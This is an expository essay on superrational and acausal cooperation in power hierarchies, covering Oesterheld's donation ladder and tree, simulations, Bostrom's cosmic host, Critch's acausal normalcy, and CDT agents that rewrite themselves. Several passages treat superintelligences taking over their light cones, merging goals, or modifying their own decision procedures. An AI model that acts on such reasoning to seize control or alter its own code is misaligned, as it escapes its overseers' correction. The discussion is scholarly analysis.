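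An incentive to help is fragile when it depends on a long chain of other players. In a game that Oesterheld calls the donation circle, each of six players can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2 for herself. If they play many rounds and see what the player before them did, they can all start by giving and then copy that player's last move. Anyone who keeps the $2 then sets off a chain of refusals that eventually reaches the player who gives to her. But if one player fails to pass the refusal on, the incentive disappears for everyone, and each additional player makes such a failure more likely. Superrational cooperation requires only that a player's choice be evidence of what the player before her does, so it can work without repetition or any causal effect on that player.

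### The donation ladder

Oesterheld's donation ladder is the same game played in a line. Players can give only to those below them, so the first player receives nothing and the last has nobody to give to. The players don't know their positions, but they know they all make decisions in similar ways. A player can't affect anyone above her, so a CDT player keeps the $2, even if the game is repeated.

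An EDT or LDT player gives if she is equally likely to be any of the n players and their choices are perfectly correlated. The chance that she has somebody above her is (n − 1)/n, and that person gives exactly when she does. Giving is therefore worth $5 × (n − 1)/n to her, and keeping is worth $2. Even with two players, giving is worth $2.50. In a ladder of a hundred, universal giving leaves 99 players $3 better off than universal keeping, and the player at the top $2 worse off.

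With imperfect correlation, let d be how much more likely the player above is to give if she gives than if she keeps. By the same reasoning as in the two-agent correlation threshold, she should give when

5d × (n − 1)/n > 2.

| Number of players, n | Value of giving if choices always match | Correlation needed, d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.50 | 80 percentage points |
| 3 | $3.33 | 60 points |
| 10 | $4.50 | 44 points |
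| 100 | $4.95 | 40 points |

A longer ladder helps only by making the player less likely to be at the top. If d is below 40 points, she should keep the $2 however many players there are. In a large universe, many weak correlations can add up when many agents share a goal, but a player on the ladder has only one possible benefactor.

A stronger agent that helps a weaker one never finds out what the weaker one did. Under ordinary reciprocity, an agent gains as much by convincingly pretending to help as by helping, and gains nothing by helping secretly. Oesterheld argues that under superrational cooperation, an agent that only pretends to help has evidence that similar agents are only pretending too, so it can gain only by sincerely trying to help, whether or not anyone sees it.

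A forum post, *It’s a ‘superrational’ extension of the proven optimality of cooperation*, calls a similar idea "vertical reciprocity". Its author reasons that every agent may be weaker than some other agent, and should therefore be nice to those weaker than itself. The author also expects a stronger agent to recognise a cooperator when they meet and treat it well. That would be a causal reward, as in indirect reciprocity, and the stronger agent could give it only if it could tell how the cooperator had behaved. The argument from relative strength still applies if the two never meet.

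Oesterheld suggests that a person's own life has the same structure. Her present self can benefit her future selves, but not the reverse. Even if she cared only about her present experiences, she might save money for her future selves because doing so would be evidence that her past selves had saved for her. Usually, though, she can check her bank balance, after which an EDT agent gets little further evidence about her past selves from deciding to save.

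### When the players know their positions

Now suppose that each player knows her position before she chooses. No. 1 has nobody above her, so giving costs her $2 and is no evidence that she will receive anything. She keeps the $2. No. 2 can work out that No. 1 will give nothing whatever No. 2 does, so she keeps her $2 too. The same reasoning applies to No. 3 and everyone below her, so nobody gives. In a ladder of a hundred, each player ends up with $2, although 99 of them would have received $5 if everyone had given.

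This pattern also appears in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where game theorists call it backward induction. Suppose two players know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. If they did not know which round would be the last, they could keep cooperating.

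In the repeated game, each player worries about how the other will react. If one cooperates unexpectedly, the other can see that her prediction was wrong and might start cooperating too. On the ladder, players can't see each other's moves, so no unexpected move can change their reasoning. Each player has to rely entirely on what she believes about the player above.

Oesterheld notes that many people find backward induction unsatisfactory even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and he lists other paradoxes that depend on it. One comes from Robert Louis Stevenson's story "The Bottle Imp", in which a bottle grants wishes, but anyone who dies owning it goes to hell, and an owner can sell it only for less than she paid. Nobody should buy it for one cent, because she could never sell it for less. Nobody should then buy it for two cents, because nobody would buy it from her for one, and so on up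 to any price. Yet buying it for a thousand dollars doesn't seem foolish, because there are so many lower prices at which to sell it. A player far down the ladder may be similarly unconcerned about No. 1.

### Must cooperation unravel?

Oesterheld thinks the unravelling may stop before it reaches everyone. No. 1 may be bound to notice that she gains by keeping the $2, and No. 2 may be bound to notice that No. 1's situation is different from her own. But No. 42 is in almost the same situation as No. 41. On this view, No. 42 loses his reason to give only if he works out what the 41 players above him will do. If he simply assumes that No. 41 will choose as he does, players with similar numbers will probably reason the same way.

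No. 42 should keep the $2 only if he is very confident that the players above him will follow this reasoning. Suppose he is 98% confident that any given player above him will carry the reasoning one step further if it has got that far. The probability that it reaches No. 41 unbroken is then 0.98⁴¹, or about 44%. Suppose also that if the chain breaks, No. 41 ignores the reasoning and chooses as No. 42 does. By giving, No. 42 then makes No. 41 about 56 percentage points more likely to give, which is worth $2.82 to him, so he should give. If he were 99% confident of each player, the reasoning would reach No. 41 with a probability of 66%, giving would be worth only $1.69, and he should keep the $2.

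But the other players can make the same calculation. At 98%, giving is worth $1.98 to No. 26 and $2.04 to No. 27, so No. 26 keeps the $2. No. 27 can predict this and is now in the position No. 2 was in before, below a player who will certainly keep the $2. Cooperation unravels again from there. So doubt about other people's reasoning does not sustain cooperation if everyone knows exactly how much doubt everyone else has. For cooperation to last, the players must also be unsure at what point others would switch between keeping and giving.

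Uncertainty about rank protects cooperation more reliably. Suppose players know only whether they are in the top two, the next two, and so on. A player in the top pair has an even chance of being No. 2. If both members of a pair choose alike, giving raises the amount she can expect to receive by $2.50 and costs her $2, so she gives. In the next pair, No. 3 receives $5 from No. 2 whatever No. 3 does, but No. 4 receives $5 only if No. 3 gives. A player with an even chance of being either one therefore has the same reason to give. So does a player in any lower pair, even if different pairs' choices are completely uncorrelated. If the gift were only $3, groups of two would be too small, but groups of four would be enough, because 3/4 × $3 = $2.25, which is more than the $2 cost.

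So the unravelling depends on very precise knowledge. If players with the same information always make the same choice, hiding the difference between No. 1 and No. 2 is enough to prevent it at the top. Oesterheld adds that agents who were already updateless before they learned their positions would also keep giving. But EDT players who know their exact positions, and know that everyone else will reason the chain through, must stop giving, however far they are from the top.

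LDT players who are not updateless are harder to assess. Each would have to suppose that her decision procedure recommends giving at her own position, then work out whether it would also recommend giving one position higher, where the same procedure receives a different input. LDT has no general account of how much the output for one input should vary with the output for another, so it does not settle whether the procedure would recommend giving to No. 41 on the supposition that it recommends giving to No. 42.

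### Trees and simulations

Power hierarchies usually branch. In Oesterheld's donation tree, all but the last few players can either keep $5 or give $2 each to at least three players further down the list. The last few can help fewer players or none. No player knows her position or whom she would help.

Suppose every player helps exactly three others if that many remain below her. The last player can help nobody, the one before her can help one, and the one before that can help two. With n players, there are then 3n − 6 gifts in all, and the average player receives

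2 × (3n − 6)/n = 6 − 12/n dollars.

With perfect correlation, giving is better than keeping the $5 only if there are more than twelve players. Even in a very long list, the average player receives at most $6 in gifts, so she needs a correlation of more than 83 points, compared with 40 on the ladder. If each player could help ten others instead of three, a correlation of 25 points would be enough in a long list.

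In this game, players who help three others can also expect help from about three. A pyramid is less favourable to cooperation. If each agent has three others below it but only one above it, an agent that gives $2 to each of three others can receive only one $2 gift, so it does better to keep the $5. Whether a strong agent has a reason to help depends on how much help it could receive from above compared with what it gives up. The number of weaker agents it could help is not a reason by itself. If the players in either structure know their exact positions, cooperation can unravel as it does on the ladder.

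Simulations are an extreme example of a power hierarchy. A civilisation that simulates another can do whatever it likes to the simulated one, which can do little in return except affect how the simulation turns out or how much computing it requires. The simulators might themselves live in a simulation, and usually could not tell how many levels lie above them. They would be in something like a donation ladder where players don't know their own positions.

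Paul Almond, whose 2010 essays Oesterheld quotes, proposed that a civilisation could use EDT to improve its own prospects in this situation. If it treats the people it simulates kindly, this is evidence that similar civilisations do the same, and so that any simulators it has will be kind to it. It might give its simulated people an afterlife in the hope of getting one itself. A civilisation that did not yet have enough computing power could set up a legal framework to ensure that its successors ran such simulations.

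Almond also considered a civilisation that refused to run simulations, to make it less likely that it was in one. Oesterheld points out that this might have almost no effect. Suppose that 1% of unsimulated civilisations run simulations, and that each of these simulates a million civilisations. There are then 10,000 simulated civilisations for every unsimulated one, so a civilisation's chance of being simulated is about 99.99%. If its own decision to run simulations were evidence that 2% of unsimulated civilisations do so, rather than 1%, that chance would rise only to about 99.995%. How a civilisation treats those it simulates can matter more. If treating them kindly made its own simulators 10 percentage points more likely to be kind, its chance of kind treatment would rise by nearly 10 points.

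Oesterheld thinks these arguments mainly concern civilisations that care above all about copies of themselves. A machine that wants only paperclips has no interest in an afterlife, so it would have a similar reason to be kind only if its simulators could give it paperclips or make them in their own world.

Help can also go in only one direction because of what agents care about. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that no ordinary computation can be conscious, so he thinks a universe that a computer could fully simulate contains nothing of value. The inhabitants of such universes may reason about Newcomb-like problems as he does and care about what happens in his world. Luca can promote their values in his world, but they can do nothing in their own universes that matters to him. Oesterheld thinks Luca should still help, because this makes it more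 likely that other agents, including some whom Luca cannot help, will promote his goals. As on the ladder, this gives Luca a reason only if he thinks such agents are likely enough to exist.

### Whom to help

Oesterheld credits the idea of cooperation without reciprocity to Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), which calls superrationality "subjunctive reciprocity". Drescher noticed that an agent need not be helped by the same agents it helps, but he considered cooperation on Earth and did not apply the idea to distant universes.

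A review of the book, also titled *Good and Real*, explains that Drescher relies on a "subjunctive means-end relation", a link between an act and a desired state that the act does not cause. Drescher argues that it can be rational to act for the sake of something one already knows to be true. If so, a player on the ladder might have reason to give even after learning that the player above had given to her, whereas an EDT player would keep the $2. The reviewer did not find this intuitive, at least on a first reading. Other readers have asked why the relation is more than a correlation if it is not causal.

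Drescher thought that this kind of cooperation could be a basis for morality. Oesterheld agrees that it can resemble the Golden Rule, but he objects that an agent who helps others for its own benefit need not care about them. He compares such an agent to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who acts like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. He also argues that superrationality gives an agent reason to help only other superrational agents, whereas most people also care about young children and animals, which do not reason superrationally, and about philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

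The second objection follows from Oesterheld's rule that an agent can safely exclude only those who do not cooperate superrationally at all. This exclusion is safe because it never applies to the agents who adopt it. Suppose a share q of the players on a very long ladder are superrational and always make the same choice, while everyone else keeps the $2. If the superrational players give to whoever is below them, each expects 5q dollars. If they can recognise one another and give only to other superrational players, each expects 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q dollars.

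| Share of superrational players, q | Give to nobody | Give to everyone | Give only to superrational players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.30 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| 90% | $2.00 | $4.50 | $4.70 |

Helping only superrational players makes cooperation worthwhile even when few players are superrational, as long as the players can tell who is. If only 10% are superrational, and they mistake more than one in six of the others for fellow cooperators, they would do better to help nobody.

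Narrower rules are less stable. A player might want to give only to those who could repay her. On the ladder this excludes everyone, so if all the players follow the rule, they each get $2. A strong agent might prefer to help only agents at least half as powerful as itself. If each agent in the hierarchy is ten times as powerful as the one below, no one gets help under that rule either, including the strong agent.

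Even Oesterheld's rule could collapse if agents judged one another by what they actually do. The weakest agent has nobody to help. If the second-weakest excludes it for giving nothing, the second-weakest gives nothing either, so the third-weakest has the same reason to exclude the second-weakest, and so on until nobody cooperates. To avoid this, the rule has to include agents that would help if they could. But the weaker an agent is, the fewer chances it has had to show how it treats those weaker than itself, so stronger agents may have to judge it by how it reasons.

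Oesterheld discusses a related borderline case, in which the inhabitants of a universe with very simple physical laws might see little reason to believe in other universes and might apply superrationality only to their neighbours. He thinks agents in more complex universes should still help them, because the helpers are probably also ignorant of some distant values and would not want others to exclude them for it. This suggests a generous reading of his rule, on which agents qualify for help by how they reason, even if they give nothing to outsiders.

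The boundary is also blurred because correlation comes in degrees. Oesterheld notes that two AI systems explicitly built on the same decision theory might be more strongly correlated than two humans. When two agents can help each other, a stronger correlation gives each more reason to help, but he leaves open whether this holds in more complicated networks. On the ladder, a player's reason to give depends on her correlation with the player above, while the money goes to the player below. A weak resemblance to the player below is therefore not in itself a reason to give him nothing. But if she gives only to players who closely resemble her, this is evidence that the player above does the same, and she may not know whether she resembles that player closely enough to receive money.

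A young civilisation that has never considered superrationality is a harder case. Every superrational civilisation was presumably once like this, and would have wanted help from stronger agents even then. Once superrational, however, it no longer needs a rule that protects beginners. Like the hitchhiker who has reached town, it would have to honour a policy that has already benefited it and no longer does.

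## What changes when one agent is, or thinks it is, at the top?

Oesterheld illustrates the position of a powerful civilisation with a thought experiment called Intergalactic relations. Civilisations have arisen at different times on different planets, so some are far more advanced than others. Most partly conceal themselves, and nobody knows which is the strongest. The leader of one civilisation comes across another that still suffers from diseases her own could cure at once. Her advisers point to its weak defences and recommend destroying it and taking its resources.

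Although the weaker civilisation cannot retaliate, Oesterheld thinks the leader should reject the advice if her decision is strongly enough correlated with those of other civilisations. A stronger civilisation may one day find hers, and her restraint is evidence that its leader will show restraint too. But if she learned that her civilisation was the strongest, she would be like the first player on the donation ladder, who has nobody above her and gains $2 by not donating. She would then have a superrational reason to spare the weaker civilisation only if she had committed herself beforehand or was updateless.

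This reason weakens gradually as she becomes more confident of being the strongest. Let q be the probability that a player on the ladder assigns to being first, and let d be how much more likely the player above is to give if she gives. She can receive the $5 only if somebody is above her, so she should give when

5d(1 − q) > 2.

| Correlation, d | She should give if her chance of being first is |
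|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | below 60% |
| 80 points | below 50% |
| 50 points | below 20% |
| 40 points or less | never low enough |

The leader has more at stake than a player on the ladder. Suppose she values her civilisation's survival 1,000 times as much as the resources she could seize, and d is 20 points. She should then spare the weaker civilisation if she thinks there is more than a 0.5% chance that a stronger one will find hers and face the same choice.

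### Concealed strength

Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might hide partly so that none of them learns which is strongest. A civilisation's decision to hide is evidence that similar ones are hiding too. If they all advertised their power, the strongest would recognise its position and lose its reason to be friendly.

A civilisation could still learn something about its rank from the others it finds. If there are ten civilisations and it has met k of them at random, all weaker than itself, its chance of being the strongest is (k + 1)/10. With the ladder's payoffs and a correlation of 80 points, it should stop sparing weaker civilisations once it has found five of them. In a universe of a million civilisations, finding a hundred weaker ones would raise its chance of being the strongest to only about 0.01%. That estimate is too high if the strongest civilisations hide best, because the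 ones it finds are then not a random sample.

Seeing no other civilisations can be similarly uninformative. Suppose a civilisation starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a stronger one is within reach. If 90% of stronger civilisations would be invisible to it, seeing nobody lowers that chance only to 47%. If 10% would be invisible, the chance falls to 9%.

But secrecy can also provoke attacks. Kuusela and Roy's *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* simulates civilisations that struggle to work out one another's intentions and may destroy potential threats before they grow. In this "Hobbesian trap", civilisations attack because they fear being attacked. The simulated civilisations also reason about what others believe and plan, which, as the title indicates, makes the trap worse.

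Suppose, for example, that a civilisation loses 5 units of utility by attacking first and 100 by being attacked first, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is greater than 5%. Suppose also that 2% of civilisations are aggressive and 10% of the peaceful ones are frightened enough to attack. The total chance of being attacked is then 2% + 98% × 10% = 11.8%. This is above 5%, so a peaceful civilisation that works it out will attack too.

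Civilisations would therefore do best to hide their strength but reveal their intentions. That could be difficult, because the best evidence of how a civilisation treats weaker ones is its record with them, and that record also reveals something about its power. Superrational civilisations would have another reason not to attack first, since doing so would be evidence that stronger civilisations do the same.

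### What an updateless agent does at the top

Suppose that ten players on the ladder choose a policy before they learn their positions, and that they all choose the same one.

| Policy | Total for the ten players | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Always give | $45 | $4.50 |
| Give unless first | $42 | $4.20 |
| Never give | $20 | $2.00 |

If everyone gives, nine players receive $5. Exempting No. 1 saves her $2 but costs No. 2 $5, and the other eight still get $5 each. Each player has a one in ten chance of being No. 1 and the same chance of being No. 2, so the exemption lowers her expected payoff by 30 cents. Exempting No. 2 as well would lower it by another 30 cents.

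The last player's gift would reach nobody, so letting her keep the $2 harms no one and raises the average to $4.70. The best of these policies is therefore to give whenever there is somebody below, and it applies equally to No. 1 and No. 5. An updateless player follows it even after learning that she is No. 1.

The obvious objection is that No. 1 now pays $2 and gets nothing in return. She knows that nobody is above her, and no predictor rewards her for being generous. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays would have received $10,000 herself if the coin had landed heads. No. 1 can justify paying in a similar way only if she thinks she could have been in one of the lower positions.

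This is plausible for a civilisation that became updateless while it was young. It did not yet know how powerful it would become, and its own commitment to spare the weak was evidence that stronger civilisations had made the same commitment. A civilisation that first considers the question after reaching the top never had that reason. Oesterheld bases his case for updatelessness mainly on the commitments an agent would have made in advance. He mentions other arguments that could apply to an agent that had never thought about committing itself, but he considers them less well established. How a dominant agent treats weaker agents could therefore depend on whether it studied decision theory before or after it learned its rank.

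In another of Oesterheld's examples, an agent reaches the top by a kind of lottery. Scientists suspect there is a well-hidden way to reprogram parts of the multiverse. Doing so would use up resources that all civilisations share, and one civilisation could exploit them fully, so further discoverers would add nothing. Everyone wants somebody to look for the method, but having everyone look would be wasteful.

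Oesterheld proposes that each civilisation decide at random whether to search. Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations, a search uses 1 unit of resources and always finds the method, and the method is worth 100 units to all of them together. They do best if each searches with a probability of about 0.46%, which gives a 99% chance that at least one does. Oesterheld points out that a civilisation that finds the method may be tempted to stop compromising. An updateless civilisation would use it for everyone's goals, as it would have wanted any other discoverer to do.

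### Can an agent know that it is at the top?

An agent with no visible rival could still be mistaken about its rank. Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away starts to expand towards it at 99% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, the light from the civilisation's departure takes a billion years to reach the agent, and its ships arrive only about ten million years later. The agent would see nothing unusual until that light arrived. Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that a civilisation outside a greater power's control could later come under it through contact with more advanced aliens.

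The agent might also be living in a simulation. It could then control every galaxy it sees and still depend on whoever runs the computer. A lack of interference would not prove that there are no simulators, since the simulation's purpose might require them not to intervene. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but refuse to use a serum that would guarantee it, because they want the child to choose freely.

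The agent's confidence that it is not in a simulation may depend on questions that its power cannot settle. In an example from Bostrom, a fair quantum coin toss determines whether there will be a simulator that runs enormous numbers of simulations. If only one outcome occurs, an agent might put its chance of being simulated at about 50%, assuming it does not favour a hypothesis just because the hypothesis implies that more observers exist. In the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur, in different branches. If each branch contains one unsimulated agent like this one, and one branch also contains a million simulated ones, then about 99.9998% of such agents are simulated, even if each branch gets half the weight.

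One speculation is that powerful agents would run simulations to find out who would make a good partner. A natural test would be whether a newly dominant agent destroys a weaker civilisation. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in a test that rewards mercy. It should spare the civilisation if the reward is worth more than 100 times what it would gain by destroying it. This is an ordinary causal reason, because sparing the civilisation would lead to the reward. But some testers might prefer ruthless partners. If the agent also sees a 0.9% chance of a test with an equal reward for ruthlessness, the reward would have to be worth more than 1,000 times the gain for mercy to be worthwhile.

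### Equals in other regions

An agent that really is the strongest in its region may still have many equals. In a large enough universe, countless other agents are the strongest in their own light cones. Its choices may be evidence of theirs, even though none of them is above it in a hierarchy.

*Babyeater's dilemma*, a forum post named after fictional aliens who believe it is right to eat their young, describes a similar universe. Its civilisations have ten utility functions between them. Each civilisation cares as much about aliens it will never see as about its own species, and adds up the value of what happens on every planet. They will not negotiate over their values. If two of them met, the stronger would try to conquer the weaker and impose its values.

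The same civilisations might cooperate if they were separated by great distances. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds, each with its own goal, and each civilisation controls one region. It can run the region purely for its own goal, which is worth 10 by its own standards and nothing by the other nine, or adopt a compromise worth 4 by all ten. The average region is worth 1 by any kind's standards if they all serve only themselves, and 4 if they all compromise.

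A weak correlation is enough if there are many such regions. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations hold each goal, and that one civilisation's decision to compromise raises each other civilisation's probability of compromising by d. It loses 6 from its own decision and 6d for each of the 999 others that share its goal, but gains 4d for each of the 9,000 that do not. It should compromise if d is greater than 1/5,001, or about 0.02 percentage points.

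Cooperation between equals protects a weak civilisation only if some of the equals care about it. A dominant agent that wants paperclips might spare a weak civilisation because dominant agents elsewhere value such civilisations and might make some paperclips in their own regions in return. If none of them cares about the civilisation, the agent's correlation with them is no reason to spare it.

A generous agent at the top would not necessarily restart cooperation further down, either. Suppose No. 1 on the ladder gives because her choice is correlated with those of her equals elsewhere, and No. 2 knows this. No. 2 will receive $5 whatever she does, so an EDT player in her position still keeps the $2.

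### When many agents become one

Suppose a hundred rival powers share a region, and one of them takes control of all of it. Neither Oesterheld nor Treutlein examines this change on its own, so the effects described here are an analysis based on their models, not their own conclusions.

Exchange within the region ends because the other powers have nothing left to offer. The remaining agent could become more willing to help distant ones, though, if additional resources benefit it less as it gains more. For example, if x units of resources produce √x units of what it values, an agent with 100 units gets a tenth as much from a small additional amount as an agent with 1 unit does. It therefore gives up about a tenth as much when it spends a small amount on another agent's goal. An agent that values every additional unit equally gives up the same amount however much it has.

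A single decision now commits all the region's resources. Suppose each of the hundred powers would independently have had a 30% chance of protecting a certain weak civilisation, and one protector would have been enough. The civilisation would almost certainly have survived. If one agent now makes the decision with the same probability, the civilisation has only a 30% chance of surviving. Distant agents who add up results over many such regions would see little difference, because protectors would control about 30% of the resources either way.

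Controlling more resources does not in itself change whether cooperation is worthwhile. If an agent can give a hundred times as much help but must give up a hundred times as much to do so, the ratio of benefit to loss stays the same, and so does the correlation needed to make cooperation worthwhile.

There may also be fewer similar agents elsewhere. If every region goes from a hundred powers to one, only a hundredth as many agents make decisions. This reduction can matter when correlations are weak. In the earlier calculation, with a correlation of 1 percentage point and 10,000 agents sharing each goal, help had to be worth more than 1.01 times what the helper gives up. With only 100 agents sharing each goal, it must be worth more than 1.99 times what the helper gives up. In an infinite universe, the reduction would make no difference.

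On the other hand, the remaining agents might be more strongly correlated. They face the same unusual problem of what to do with an entire light cone, and they may make fewer mistakes than the powers they replaced. If their correlation were 10 percentage points instead of 1, help would have to be worth only 1.09 times what the helper gives up, even with just 100 agents sharing each goal.

But the agents that reach the top may not be typical. One forum commenter imagines two civilisations that start out nearly identical. One makes sacrifices to accommodate weaker allies as it expands, and the other seizes whatever it can. The commenter is not sure which would win if they met. If 20% of civilisations were superrational cooperators, but their sacrifices made them half as likely as the others to become dominant, they would make up only 11% of dominant agents. A dominant cooperator would then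 have fewer counterparts whose choices were correlated with its own.

A region might also come under one agent's control by agreement instead of conquest. The agent's goal would then be a compromise between its predecessors' goals, so their bargaining would continue to affect what it did.

### Superintelligences that merge

The essayist Scott Alexander extended this idea of merging by agreement to the whole multiverse, partly as an April Fools' Day joke. He begins with two superintelligences in the same universe, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they replace themselves with a successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a ratio of 60 to 40. This avoids the destruction of war and lets the successor use each resource for whichever product it suits best.

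Alexander then imagines superintelligences that each control a separate universe. They cannot meet, but they work out which others exist and how they would all bargain. Each replaces its own values with an average of everyone's. The stronger ones might reason, as in counterfactual mugging, that they could have been weak themselves, and so give the weaker ones more weight than their power alone would earn. Together they would form a single entity across many universes that maximises the total utility of all its members, and Alexander observes that a utilitarian would call this the moral law.

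He argues that joining such a pact is always in a superintelligence's own interest, but this depends on the weights. If one superintelligence has 90 resources and another has 10, dividing everything equally takes 40 from the stronger one. Before it knew which of the two it was, it would have had a reason to accept this division only if it had diminishing returns to resources. With square-root returns, keeping their own resources gives them an average utility of (√90 + √10)/2, or about 6.3, and sharing equally gives each √50, or about 7.1. If utility equals the quantity of resources, the average is 50 either way. Oesterheld suggests making the gains from a compromise proportional to the resources that each set of values contributes, so that powerful groups have a reason to take part.

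A comment on *Acausal normalcy* makes the more basic objection that agents must agree on how to combine their utility functions before they can merge them, and different groupings can give different results. For example, if some functions are added and others multiplied, the order matters, just as (2 + 3) × 4 is 20 but 2 + (3 × 4) is 14. The agents therefore need some rules for dealing with one another before they can have a shared goal. They would also have to check that no group of civilisations could merge against the whole and overthrow it.

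In his work on breakaway groups, Treutlein finds that a smaller group can sometimes do better outside a general compromise, which makes withdrawal a serious difficulty. A dominant agent is in some ways the member that could withdraw most easily, because no other agent can reach its region to stop it.

### A society with shared norms

Critch's essay *Acausal normalcy* describes a looser kind of association. Critch thinks that bargaining with one distant civilisation at a time is inefficient, and that a civilisation would do better to produce things many others value, so that many have reason to reward it. It could also influence which norms the others accept, partly by refusing to trade with violators.

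He expects many of these norms to concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent before crossing it. An advanced civilisation, for example, would ask for some form of consent before visiting Earth or filling another civilisation's region with copies of itself. If the leader in Intergalactic relations accepted such a norm, she would leave the weaker civilisation alone even if she knew that hers was the strongest.

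To explain how distant agents could settle on a norm by proof, Critch appeals to a result in logic called Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement "everyone follows the norm", and write □x for "x is provable". The lemma says that if a suitable formal system can prove

□(□x → x) → x,

then it can also prove x.

The proof assumes □(□x → x) → x, where □ means "it is provable that". If x is true, then □x → x is true, so if x is provable, □x → x is provable too. Together with the assumption, this lets the system prove □x → x. It can therefore also prove □(□x → x), and the assumption then gives x. In this example, the agents are willing to follow the norm once they can prove that everyone will comply if everyone's compliance is provable, and that willingness is enough to establish that they all comply.

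The lemma does not determine which norm the agents will follow. The same proof would establish a norm that lets the strong take whatever they like from the weak, if the agents were willing to accept it on the same terms. The argument for respecting boundaries therefore depends on Critch's claim that boundary-respecting norms are simple and widely acceptable. He does not think they are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

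Acausal cooperation might appeal least to an agent at the top. One reader of the essay comments that an all-powerful agent that knows its position probably has no interest in it, and that agents may generally become less interested as they become more powerful. The reader doubts that any agent could be in quite that position, but does not expect agents' uncertainty about their rank to cancel out the advantages of power exactly. Another reader compares the universe of distant civilisations to a jungle whose inhabitants may have reached an equilibrium, but whose norms would not necessarily protect an explorer who has just arrived.

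### The cosmic host

Bostrom assumes less about how powerful agents organise themselves. He defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might include galactic civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several independent ways it could, such as if the universe is infinite, if there is a multiverse or if we live in a simulation. Its members might be unified, indifferent to one another or in conflict.

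The host may be unable to control some regions directly. A dominant agent's light cone is one of them, unless the agent lives in a simulation. The host's members could still influence what happens there by doing things in their own regions that the agent cares about, on the condition that they model the agent as acting the way they wish. They might do this for various reasons. For example, one member might care how a distant agent behaves only because a second member models that agent and changes its own behaviour accordingly.

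Bostrom argues that if the host has norms, humans have reason to make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen" that follows those norms. It could probably keep some of its resources for its own purposes, but would not be entitled to choose how much influence it had. The norms might give every civilisation one vote, or give more votes to those that have more energy or arose earlier. Bostrom thinks a newcomer should not insist on whichever system seems fairest to it.

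How much an agent loses by complying depends on its goals. Bostrom believes that most humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An agent with similar preferences could achieve most of what it wanted with a small part of its region and leave the rest to others. An agent that valued the hundredth galaxy as much as the first would lose far more.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of the idea, describes it as depending on a series of assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be recognisably rational, able to coordinate across enormous distances, and have stable preferences about what happens elsewhere. Some of those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If an earlier assumption is wrong, the later ones are unsupported.

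According to the critique, several of them are doubtful. Some advanced civilisations might hide from one another, while others might have no interest in what happens beyond their own regions. Others might shut down most of their activity for billions of years, until the universe was cold enough to compute more efficiently. Civilisations with very different minds might also use different decision theories. They would have trouble predicting one another, and their choices might be only weakly correlated.

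It also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm persists because many agents expect one another to comply with it. A rule counts as domination if it survives only because somebody powerful can enforce it with almost no effort. On this definition, a dominant agent's rules for the weaker inhabitants of its region are not norms unless they also restrain the agent itself, and nobody inside the region can hold it to them. Outside pressure could come only from its equals elsewhere, where the doubts about weak correlation apply, or from simulators, who might be dominating it in turn.

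Bostrom recognises that self-interested reasons for following cosmic norms may not last, because some of them depend on uncertainty about one's own situation that a more advanced civilisation might no longer have. He compares this to choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", where people who do not know their own place in society have a selfish reason to choose rules that are fair to everyone. He also offers moral reasons, which do not disappear in the same way. A traveller who shares a sleeping compartment may have a moral reason to leave the window open if the others have all asked for it, even if she is strong enough to close it. But moral reasons would not influence a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, because they influence only agents that care about acting morally.

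## Does a dominant agent need more than causal decision theory?

A CDT agent has no reason to follow norms kept by agents it can never affect, because it treats their behaviour as fixed. It therefore runs its own region for its own goals. But an agent able to take over its light cone could presumably also rewrite its own code, and CDT itself would sometimes recommend doing so. According to the essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. Whether a dominant agent needs more than CDT therefore depends partly on what it would replace CDT with.

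### Why a CDT agent would change itself

Oesterheld illustrates the motive with another version of the donation game. Omega, the perfect predictor from counterfactual mugging, tells a woman that it will copy her atom by atom tonight and that she will play against nineteen copies tomorrow. The payoffs are a thousand times the usual ones, so a player can either give each of the others $2,000 or take $5,000 for herself. Omega leaves her a book on how to use self-hypnosis to commit to any action. She follows CDT and cares only about her own money.

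Once the copies exist, no player can influence another, so all twenty will defect and get $5,000 each. But tonight there is only one of her, and the copies will inherit any change she makes to herself before she is copied. If she hypnotises herself into cooperating, she causes the nineteen others to cooperate too, and she gets 19 × $2,000 = $38,000. Under CDT, she should therefore read the book tonight, even though it will make her act against CDT in the morning.

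Soares and Fallenstein use a similar case to show that CDT's recommendation depends on timing. An agent can modify itself at time 1. Somebody copies it at time 2, both copies can modify themselves at time 3, and at time 4 they play a prisoner's dilemma that gives each of them 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. At time 1, CDT recommends that the agent turn itself into a cooperator, because this raises its payoff from 1 to 2. If the agent misses that chance, CDT recommends no change at time 3, even though the agent's goals are the same, because each copy now treats the other's decision as independent of its own.

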